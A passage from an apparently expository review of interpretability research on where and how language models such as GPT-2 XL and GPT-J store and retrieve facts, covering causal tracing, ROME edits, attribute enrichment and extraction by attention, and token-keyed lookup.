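They used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. Many of these had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. For each fact they computed a tracing effect at every layer, by restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs and expressing the recovery as a share of the lost probability. They then applied ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false object:

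rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

A score of 1 means that the model became certain of the new answer.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, which is weak and opposite to the expected direction. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

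ROME's rewrite scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so a weak correlation with the tracing effect was likely whatever the trace measured. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits in the last layer. Scores for reworded prompts have more room to vary, but even there the tracing effect added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variation that the layer explained.

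The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the analysis used only the tracing effect at the last subject token. It held as well for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The explanation that every layer stores a little of everything is less convincing for those facts.

Even so, the finding does not directly contradict the original hypothesis. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case an edit should work in many places. But the same conjecture undermines their use of editing as confirmation, because an edit that works almost everywhere can't reveal where the old fact was stored. Editing also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, well outside the middle range.

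### Where a fact is and where it can be overwritten

Hase and colleagues offer an interpretation under which the tracing results still hold. They suggest that causal tracing measures where a model's states carry factual information, while editing tests where an intervention can best change the answer. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so a strong enough new term at one layer could override what several others contribute. On this interpretation, many layers could store a fact, although only some do.

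They saw a problem with this themselves. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the sum. They support this point with the same 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, that Meng and colleagues had cited for the claim that layers can be swapped with little harm.

One way to test the distinction is to erase facts instead of replacing them. A new fact might be written in any layer, but erasing an old one should work best where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested erasure on 489 facts by editing the model to make the true object as unlikely as possible. With four editing methods, the tracing effect added at most 0.3 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer. This counts against the simple form of the reply, in which only writing new facts is independent of location. It doesn't refute the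 reply altogether, because an edit can make "Seattle" less likely by adding something that suppresses it in later layers while the original association stays in place.

The tracing effect was most closely related to edit success when the edit resembled causal tracing. Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Even then, the tracing effect explained only up to 3.2 percentage points of additional variation in edit success, far less than the choice of layer did.

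*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. An MLP has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so its second matrix maps some patterns of neuron activity to zero. One of these silent patterns may still differ between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Another pattern might push the model towards "Rome" if activated, but be the same for both prompts and therefore play no part in the normal answer. An intervention along a combination of the two patterns can use the difference in the silent one to activate the other.

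Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that behaved in this way. Changing the activity along one of them made the model say "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the silent part, and copying over the layer's entire activity from the Colosseum prompt had almost no effect. So an intervention inside the layer could change the model's answer even though the layer as a whole contributed little to the difference between the two answers.

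Makelov and colleagues then showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL are very nearly equivalent to interventions of this kind. When they removed the silent part from these interventions, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in an MLP layer that had no role in recalling the fact. ROME normally edits layer 18, just below the layers where the match is close, so the result doesn't show that the original edits worked this way. They also did not check whether related facts changed along with the edited one.

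Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a similar point about truthful answering in Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. A probe had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. With a standard intervention, changing those heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence for that location. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible intervention on each set, the selected heads and, in many cases, the random ones did about as well as training the whole model. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were each enough on their own.

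This experiment concerned attention heads and a general tendency, not MLP layers and particular facts, so it doesn't show where GPT-2 XL stores the Space Needle's location. It does show which comparison an editing experiment needs. Meng and colleagues had partly made that comparison by applying one editing method at every layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and Hase and colleagues accept that this holds on average. The best average layer is harder to interpret. An edit can't target the Space Needle until the model has combined the tokens of its name, and it comes too late once attention has moved the information to later tokens. Edits might therefore work best in the middle layers even if the old fact were stored elsewhere.

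### What happens to the old fact

If an edit overrides an association instead of replacing it, the old answer might come back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found prompts that bring it back in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Before the prompt, they added text such as the old answer's Wikipedia summary, the old answer repeated, or a question containing it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME edits scored 100% on the plain prompts, but the model returned to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the added text. They had selected test cases in which such reversals occur, so these rates don't represent edits in general.

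They also looked at where the old answer came from. At the last subject token, the new answer became weaker in the early layers but still ranked above the old one. Certain attention heads in later layers then added the old answer at the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge, which would count against a hypothesis in which late attention only copies. But every added text names or describes the old answer, so a head that only copies could have taken it from there.

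Two other papers show that edits leave recognisable marks in the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* adds a rank-one term to the old matrix without removing anything, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the form of this term to identify the edited layer. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) undoes selected edits in GPT-2 XL, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. It splits the edited matrix into simple components and, among the strongest, shrinks those that respond to the edit. In models with 100 edits, reversing either one edit or 50 together brought the answers close to the intended ones in most settings. This would be hard to explain if editing destroyed the old association, but it doesn't show where the association is stored. Removing the added term approximately restores the old weights, so the model would recover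 the fact whether that layer or a different one had stored it.

The evidence that early-site MLP layers take part in recall therefore still rests on the tracing and severing experiments. ROME adds the narrower but useful finding that neuron activity at the last subject token identifies the subject well enough for one change, tied to that activity, to alter answers about the subject without altering answers about most neighbouring subjects.

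### What the key encodes

The hypothesis requires the MLP's input to "encode a subject", but Meng and colleagues don't specify what kind of encoding. ROME would work whether the input represents the entity abstractly or represents the exact token sequence of its name. When ROME computes the key, it varies the words before the name but never the name itself. The reworded prompts used to test generalisation also keep the name unchanged, so the generalisation score can't be used to tell which kind of encoding the MLP receives.

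The key may sometimes be even smaller, as with "Mitsubishi Electric". In the prompt about where "Madame de Montesson" died, the decisive state is at "Madame", so the answer may depend more on the French title than on the particular woman.

According to the update formula, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris would also apply to the tower's Japanese name only if that name produced nearly the same neuron activity (its key) at layer 18 as the English name, after weighting by C⁻¹. If the two keys have little in common, the edited model will still place the tower in Seattle when the prompt is in Japanese.

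## The view that the subject is enriched first and the attribute extracted later

Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed even in layers where causal tracing shows little effect. That mismatch led Geva and colleagues in 2023 to study how a model retrieves facts rather than where it stores them. In their account, the early site collects many attributes of the subject, and attention in higher layers extracts the one needed to complete the prompt.

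The correct continuation of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". Starting near the bottom of the model, MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at the last subject token. The causal mask prevents that token from attending to the words after it, so the attributes added there can't depend on which one the prompt requires. Information about ownership moves from the words after the name to the last position, where attention in the upper layers uses it to extract "Apple" from the subject's state.

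Geva and colleagues tested the account on CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

### When the subject and the relation reach the last position

The first experiment used attention knockout, which blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% relative to the normal run. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

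Most of the subject information comes from the last subject token, although the architecture doesn't require this. In GPT-2 XL, when the last position could attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the model usually still made the same prediction if that token was the last one. If the token came earlier in the subject, the answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

The 60% figure is partly an artefact. In GPT-style models, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is, and the first token often belongs to the subject. When the researchers left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the prediction's probability by at most 40%. The relation figures also shrank. In GPT-J, blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20% with the first position blocked and by under 5% with it open. The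 two peaks still appeared in the same order.

Knockout can also miss information that travelled earlier. If the subject's attributes reached "is" or "owned" in layers below the blocked ones, the last position could still get them from there. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block several layers at once to reduce it. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the direct connection matters, but a small drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

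The order of the two has held up in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the hidden state at the last token from one prompt into another, one layer at a time, in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. If the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France, a state from a prompt about France's language can change the answer to "French", and a state from a prompt about Japan's capital can change it to "Tokyo". Changing the relation began to work 10 to 16 layers earlier than changing the country, where the start is defined as the layer from which the success rate stays above 40%. With a 50% threshold, the gap narrows to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order is the same in all four models. Some of the prompts asked for plurals or past tenses, so this timing doesn't seem to be limited to facts about named entities.

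### Attributes in the subject's state

To see what the subject's state contains, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary and inspected the highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the state in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark", among others. They then defined the attributes rate to measure this over the whole sample:

attributes rate = (top 50 tokens found among the subject's candidate words) / 50

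The candidate words come from Wikipedia. For each subject, the researchers used BM25, a standard search algorithm, to retrieve 100 paragraphs and kept those that contain the subject's exact name in the text or a title. This left 54 to 58 paragraphs on average. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. About 1,150 candidates per subject remained for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J. If 20 of the top 50 tokens are on the subject's list, the rate is 40%.

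At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. It was also high in the layers where the knockout had shown subject information moving to the end of the prompt.

This rate measures related words, which need not be attributes. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two would count if any retrieved paragraph mentions them. The candidate lists of two ice hockey players must overlap heavily, so a state that contained only "ice hockey player" could score fairly well for either. Scoring one player's state against the other's list would show how much of the rate is specific to the individual.

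The individual token lists also leave it unclear when the model adds related terms. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the published tokens from layer 25 of GPT-2 XL are words such as "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Architects", with nothing about hockey. "NHL" and "Rangers" appear in the list for layer 35. The MLP peak in the causal trace is around layer 17, so either the model adds the hockey terms well after the early site, or it has them earlier in a form that the projection doesn't reveal.

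Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection only approximates what a state contains, especially in early layers. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduces a different way of inspecting hidden states, says more strongly that vocabulary projection fails in early layers, where a model resolves which entity a name refers to. A better fit between upper-layer states and the vocabulary could therefore account for part of the rise. Against this, Geva and colleagues point to the low rate in the token embeddings and to a further rise in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. This evidence makes it unlikely that the whole trend is an artefact, but it doesn't show at which layer the attributes first appear.

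*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) builds on the finding that subject states are rich in attributes. It trains a simple probe on these states, without using the vocabulary, to predict how much a model knows about the subject. The probe could also pick up cues to how well known the subject is, so it provides indirect evidence that any particular attribute is present.

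### Where the attributes come from

The attributes could come from the embeddings of the name's tokens, from attention or from the MLP layers. The embeddings already contain some attributes. The embedding of the best single token in a name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, which is unsurprising for a name like "iPod Classic". Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name lowered the rate to 4.1% and 11.5%, far below the rates in the upper layers.

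Geva and colleagues then set the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate further up, at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J, measured at layer 22.

Choe and colleagues' 2025 replication, which found that early attention also matters in Qwen models, used a looser form of the metric. They argued that exact matching penalises larger models, which often produce a suitable word that differs from the one in the Wikipedia text. Their version therefore counts a token if its similarity to any candidate word, as measured by a separate language model, is at least 0.7. This includes suitable words that exact matching misses, but it can also include unsuitable ones,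 since a token only has to resemble one word on the subject's list.

Individual MLP neurons give some idea of what the early layers add. For each subject, Geva and colleagues projected the output vectors of the neurons that contributed most and picked out examples by hand. For Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 promoted "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Orchestra". For the rocket company United Launch Alliance, a neuron in layer 1 promoted "jet", "aircraft" and "rockets". These words describe kinds of people and things, and those for Bernstein would fit many other musicians. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one neuron promoted "midfielder" and "striker" but also "touchdowns", a term from a different sport.

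On this evidence, much of the early enrichment may consist of categories. Geva and colleagues say quantifying it is difficult and leave that to future work, and a handful of examples can't show how common category neurons are. The examples also don't rule out more specific neurons. Yona and colleagues have since reported early-layer neurons that respond to a single entity, with the clearest evidence in Qwen2.5-7B.

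### Extraction by attention

The subject's state contains many words, only one of which answers the prompt. If attention extracts that word, it should appear in what attention adds at the last position. Geva and colleagues projected each layer's attention output at that position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer.

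In GPT-2 XL the rate was 68.2%, with events in about two layers per prompt on average. They occurred mainly in the upper layers, where blocking the subject had done the most damage. In GPT-J the rate was 76.7%. The researchers then repeated the count while restricting which tokens the last position could attend to:

| Tokens open to the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 68.2% | 76.7% |
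| All except the last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All except the subject's tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject's tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

Blocking only the last subject token removes almost half of the extractions, which fits the three-step account well. Blocking everything except the last subject token and the last position itself, the two positions the account depends on, preserves about two thirds of the extractions in GPT-2 XL but less than half in GPT-J. Some of that loss probably comes from the first-token artefact, because this restriction usually blocks the first token too. Other positions may also contribute to extraction. *Back Attention* (2025) divides the recall of a single fact into four stages, with enrichment and extraction at both the entity and the words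 that express the relation.

In 30.2% of prompts, GPT-2 XL's attention still produces the answer without access to the subject. The tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt could have relayed the subject information, or the model might have predicted a likely answer from the relation alone.

MLP layers at the last position also produce the answer for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J. Attention layers do so more often, but in almost a third of GPT-2 XL's correct answers, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. In those cases, the answer may emerge from several weaker contributions, as in the additive mechanism that *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes.

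Attention raises the required attribute above many other candidates, rather than simply copying the top-ranked word from the subject's state. Geva and colleagues checked the answer's rank in the subject's state at each extraction event, defined as a case where the answer ranks first in the attention output. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

An average rank near 1,000 also limits what the attributes rate can show, since that metric covers only the top 50 tokens. A few very poor ranks could account for that average, so the answer may be in the top 50 for many prompts. For the other prompts, the attributes rate counts only words other than the answer. The heads might read the answer from a direction in the state that the vocabulary projection doesn't capture, or they might supply it themselves.

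### Associations in the attention weights

To see whether attention heads supply answers themselves, Geva and colleagues examined their weights. The matrix W that determines what a head carries over from a position can be combined with the token embeddings E:

G = Eᵀ W E

This gives a very large table. The row for an input token, such as "iPod", contains a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high score means the head would promote that token when attending to "iPod". For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head had the answer among the ten highest scores in the row of at least one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings from subject to answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest mappings covered hundreds of associations, such as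 "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Korea" with "Seoul".

This view clearly departs from the storage hypothesis, in which late attention only copies what the middle MLP layers have retrieved. Geva and colleagues place part of the knowledge in the attention weights and find that the MLP contribution starts in the lowest layers, well below layer 18, where ROME edits GPT-2 XL. Editing one MLP matrix would then leave any copy of the old association in the late heads untouched. That is one possible reason the old answers returned in the edited models that Xie and colleagues tested.

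Transformers can in principle store facts in either their attention layers or their MLPs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves this for a small transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP, on an artificial recall task. This model can answer every question correctly if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The proof doesn't show how GPT-2 XL divides its knowledge between the two.

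The individual mappings look much less like knowledge of particular entities. For Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, the head maps "van" to "Amsterdam". Another head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "von" to "German". For the baseball player Barry Zito, the head maps the token "ito" to "pitcher". A head that maps "van" to "Amsterdam" would promote "Amsterdam" for any subject with "van" in the name, which would sometimes be correct. As Geva and colleagues note, the table is an approximation, because a real head receives the subject's processed state rather than the bare embedding of "van".

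Selecting prompts that a model answers correctly doesn't ensure that it recalled the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) note that a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. They built separate datasets for exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and generic language modelling. Their results confirmed that the middle MLP layers are important for exact recall, but late MLP layers at the last position were critical for heuristics and guesswork. Geva and colleagues' prompts probably mix several of these cases, so their averages may not exactly describe any single mechanism.

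### How much enrichment an answer needs

If this account is right, extraction should also fail when attention receives the subject's state before enrichment has finished. Geva and colleagues took the subject tokens' states from layer 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20 and fed them to attention at every higher layer. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens had a smaller effect, which suggests that the relation needs little processing.

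But most of the recovery came from the first layer alone. The extraction rate was 5% when the researchers used the embeddings of the non-subject tokens, and 59% when they used those tokens' states after layer 1. They also report a major increase at this layer for the subject's tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that enrichment has to continue up to layer 40 before attention can extract the answer.

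In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how early the subject's state is sufficient for a correct answer in two newer models. They copied the subject's states after a given layer unchanged into all higher layers, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Over 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

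Hochman and colleagues also searched for a minimal path, meaning a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed her state through selected layers only and gave the skipped layers the states of Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English". The resulting paths had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of Llama's paths and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search could end at any layer, it found a different path for about four in five facts, usually a longer one that ended at a much later layer. They conclude that several layers have to process the subject together and that no single layer retrieves a fact. They add that the later-ending paths may not be used in a normal run.

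One of their tests complicates the view that the subject is fully enriched before later tokens use it. They inserted the state from the end of the path into all higher layers while the lower layers held the states of the other subject. Llama then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56.1%. For those facts, later tokens must also have used less processed versions of the subject.

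Like a causal trace, the early cut-off doesn't show whether the state at "Merkel" already contains "German" by layer 5 or only identifies the person, leaving later components to supply the language. Freezing the state doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because the model still processes the later tokens normally.

The same ambiguity affects Agarwal's finding that entity information is available from the earliest layers. Copying the state at "Japan" into the position of "France" changed the answer to "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers. In the earliest layers, however, this is nearly the same as replacing one word in the prompt with another. The swap would work there in any model that gets both capitals right, wherever the model retrieves them.

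### Why a rich state need not be abstract

The attributes rate doesn't support the conclusion that a state full of attributes is an abstract representation of the entity. The conclusion is easy to draw because, if the state for "FBI" contains "agents", "crime" and "Washington", it seems to represent the organisation and no longer the three letters.

A model could learn to add words related to the FBI after the token "FBI", and separately learn to add many of the same words after the exact sequence "Federal Bureau of Investigation", with no connection between the two entries. Both states would score highly, because the metric is computed for each name separately and doesn't compare two names for the same thing. Zeroing the early MLP layers would destroy both scores. Attention could extract "Washington" from either state, and blocking attention to the last subject token would prevent it. This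 model would produce every main result of Geva and colleagues, even though all its knowledge is keyed to token sequences.

A team at Google DeepMind studied a real example of such a lookup, in which early MLP layers map the tokens of an athlete's name to a sport. These layers use the name to enrich the subject with an attribute.

A state could also be abstract without being rich. It might be an arbitrary identifier, the same for "FBI" and the full name, with no readable attributes until later layers used it to retrieve them. Its attributes rate would be low. The rate therefore does not measure what distinguishes an entity representation from a token-keyed lookup.

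Hochman and colleagues looked for something closer to identity by testing whether a model could reproduce the subject's name from its state. They inserted states from along the path into an unrelated prompt of names followed by descriptions, which leads the model to write out the name. Llama reproduced the full name for only 12.9% of the facts, and Qwen for 9.1%. They infer that a model can retrieve an attribute without first forming a recognisable identity state. But the test requires one particular spelling. A state that was the same for every name of the FBI might reproduce "Federal Bureau of Investigation" less reliably than a state tied to those exact words.

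A direct test needs at least two names for the same subject. The researcher could insert the state from "FBI" into a prompt that contains the full name and check whether later layers extract the same answers from it. Even if they do, two separate entries could have produced similar states if the model learned the same facts under both names. A stronger test uses a fact that appeared in training under only one name. If the model can recall it under the other name, the two names must share more than separate lists of the same facts.

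## The view that facts are looked up from the tokens of the name

Token-keyed lookup explains the results so far without assuming that the model represents the Space Needle as an entity. On this view, training has tied words such as "Seattle" and "tower" to the sequence "The", "Space", "Need", "le", and the early layers add those words to the hidden state whenever the sequence occurs. The model stores these associations under particular ways of writing the name.

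### What the causal mask already implies

The position of the early site doesn't show whether the model looks facts up from the tokens of the name or first establishes which entity the prompt is about. The effect peaks at the last subject token, "le", where the name is complete. Both mechanisms need the complete name, and under the causal mask it isn't available at any earlier position. Any mechanism that needs the whole name therefore predicts a site at the last subject token or later.

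The last subject token is normally also the last token the experimenter damages, and that alone could have produced the peak. Meng and colleagues checked this in 2022 by also adding noise to the token after the name. The effects became somewhat smaller, but the early site stayed at the end of the name.

The mask would also allow retrieval one token later, at "is", which can attend to all of "The Space Needle". In 2025, Choe and colleagues found signs of this for short names. They traced 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and in every model they tested, the token right after the subject had a larger effect than it does with longer names. They suggest that a one-token name has too few positions for facts to accumulate, so the next token compensates. The next token may instead matter because it shows that the name has ended. "Windows" may be the operating system or the beginning of "Windows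 Media Player", and only the following word shows which. Both a token-keyed lookup and an entity representation could use that cue.

Without a causal mask, the subject's state can also contain information about the question. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA-8B, one of the masked diffusion models that also show the two-site pattern. They replaced the subject with blank tokens instead of adding noise. Restoring the attention outputs of layer 0 together with the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 recovered 94% of the lost probability. Layer 0's attention kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation in that layer, and 21% when they could attend only to one another.

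In LLaDA, the early MLP layers receive a mixture of the subject and the wording of the question, which a GPT-style model can't form at "le". The experiment treats the subject's tokens as a group, so it doesn't show which of them matters most. Earlier traces of LLaDA peak at the last subject token, but this fits both kinds of key equally well, since that token completes both the sequence and the reference to the entity.

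### When an earlier token decides

A mechanism that needs only part of a name can start sooner. Meng and colleagues published several traces from GPT-2 XL in which this seems to happen, along with one in which an unusual name follows the normal pattern.

"NTFS", a file system developed by Microsoft, is a typical case. GPT-2 XL processes the name as separate letters, and the decisive MLP outputs are at the final "S". Many other names end in the same letter, so the lookup key must also include the earlier letters, which attention can bring in. This is consistent with both a lookup keyed to the exact sequence and an entity state that the model builds from the sequence.

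In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". The last words of the name hardly matter, although some information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". Microsoft makes most products whose names start with "Windows", so a link from that token to the company gives the right answer without identifying the product. But "Windows" is also the complete name of an operating system, and the model may have retrieved the maker of that system. In that case, the key could still be an entity, though not the subject of the prompt.

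"Mitsubishi Electric" is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-2 XL places the company's headquarters in Tokyo mainly because of the first word, which could reflect a fact about the Mitsubishi group or just an association between the token and the city. Tracing a company whose name begins with "Mitsubishi" but whose headquarters are elsewhere would show whether the second word ever changes the answer.

The clearest example for the token reading is "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive word is "Madame", a title shared by thousands of women. GPT-2 XL probably completes the sentence about her place of death by using the fact that women called "Madame" tend to live and die in France. Saynova and colleagues would class this as a heuristic rather than exact recall.

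In another trace, no run of MLP outputs inside the name is decisive. The model seems to answer "piano" because the prompt contains the word "performing", apparently without looking up the subject.

Meng and colleagues call some of these cases representative but don't count them. The average over 1,000 facts peaks at the last subject token, which suggests that they are a minority. Their number is hard to estimate, however, because the sample includes only prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model answers "Microsoft" whenever a program's name contains "Windows", the sample keeps the prompts about programs Microsoft made and leaves out those about programs from other companies.

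### Patterns of token expression

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, by Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), is the most direct challenge to the storage hypothesis. They argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow which, and that these don't amount to knowledge. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, the newest of which dates from 2023.

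They first tested whether the methods that locate facts also locate grammar, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun. If they do, then finding a location is not a sign of factual knowledge. They found one neuron in BERT associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which they had not used to find the neuron.

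The same intervention made "scattered" less likely. Grammar allows "scattered rioting", but the word usually comes before a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, rather than a grammatical rule. Such neurons also had limited influence, since switching them off overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. They are in BERT's top layers, so this part of the study is more relevant to what MLPs can store in general than to the early site.

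Next they ran causal traces of agreement in GPT-2 XL. For "The key to the cabinets", where the verb has to be "is", the early MLP site and late attention site were no longer distinct. Averaged over many such sentences, the effect of MLP outputs peaked at layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25. A trace of "Rebecca was criticizing these good", with "documentaries" as the target, didn't show the two sites either. This is weak evidence because the probability of "documentaries" only ranges from about 0.005% to 0.006% across the plot.

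If the early site's layers retrieve facts about a subject, we would expect them to matter less for choosing between "is" and "are", so missing sites in grammatical traces aren't evidence against the view that models process names at the early site. The factual traces are a stronger objection, because Niu and colleagues point to individual facts for which MLP outputs have strong effects at both the early and the late site. When they repeated the average over many facts, the effects of MLP and attention layers did separate between the two sites, but a weaker MLP effect remained at the late site. The average pattern therefore holds, but a single trace is an unreliable guide to the roles of the two kinds of layer.

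### Edits in reverse and in other words

The third part of Niu and colleagues' study tests whether a ROME edit has the consequences that a changed belief would have. One such consequence is symmetry, meaning that the new fact should also hold in the other direction. They edited a country's capital in the model and then prompted it with the new capital. If the edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, the prompt "Rome is the capital of" should make "Canada" more likely than "Italy". They used 703 facts of this kind and 234 in which the edit went from the city to the country.

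To test synonyms, they changed a person's field of work and then asked for an occupation. If Anaxagoras works in linguistics instead of philosophy, then "linguist" should be more likely than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". There were 568 of these tests, covering 50 fields.

| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% (synonym) |
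| GPT-2 XL | Is the capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | Has the capital | 99.79% | 25.17% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Field of work | 100% | 58.36% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Is the capital of | 100% | 33.40% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Has the capital | 100% | 33.64% (symmetry) |

The edits clearly fall short of changing a belief, but it is less clear that they fail because the key consists of tokens. ROME attaches the new value to a key, the neuron activity at "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain "Canada". The update changes the edited layer's output at "Rome" only to the extent that the key there resembles the key at "Canada". The edit would therefore fail the symmetry test even if Canada's key were a perfectly abstract representation of the country. The test shows that the edited association runs in one direction, a limitation that the LessWrong post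 *But is it really in Rome* also lists.

Guo and colleagues improved on this in diffusion models by writing a second association, keyed to the new object. Success on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B, while published editing methods for autoregressive models gained less than three percentage points. The improvement required a separate entry for each direction, as expected if a lookup can find a value from its key but not a key from its value.

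The synonym test has a different problem. ROME is designed to limit changes to the model's predictions after "Anaxagoras is a". Niu and colleagues used almost exactly this prompt to look for the new occupation, so ROME was working against the change they were testing for. Their test also varies the answer while keeping the subject's name the same.

In one published example that does vary the key, they edited GPT-2 XL so that it continued "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The edited model still answered "dentist" when "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache". We would expect this if the model looked facts up by token, but this is only one example, and it uses a common noun rather than a name.

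Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues count something as knowledge only if replacing an expression with an equivalent one doesn't change the answer. A table that returns "Seattle" only for the tower's English name fails that standard, but it would still count as storing a factual association as Meng and colleagues use the term.

### A memory with neurons for every pair

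Recent theory shows what a pure lookup would cost. In the construction by Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, each subject, relation and answer is a single token. Their embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so no subject resembles any other. The MLP has three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer, and each neuron squares its input. One of the three supplies the answer:

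input weights = embedding of the subject + embeddings of all relations that link it to the answer

output = embedding of the answer

Suppose the MLP receives the sum of "Marie Curie" and "nationality". The neuron for Curie and Poland matches both parts, so its input is 2 and its activation is 4. The neuron for Curie and Germany matches only the subject, and the neuron for Einstein and Germany matches only the relation, so each has an activation of 1. "Poland" therefore gets a score of 4 and "Germany" a score of 2. In the setting of the proof, where each relation assigns every subject a different answer, the right answer always scores 4 and every other answer scores 2.

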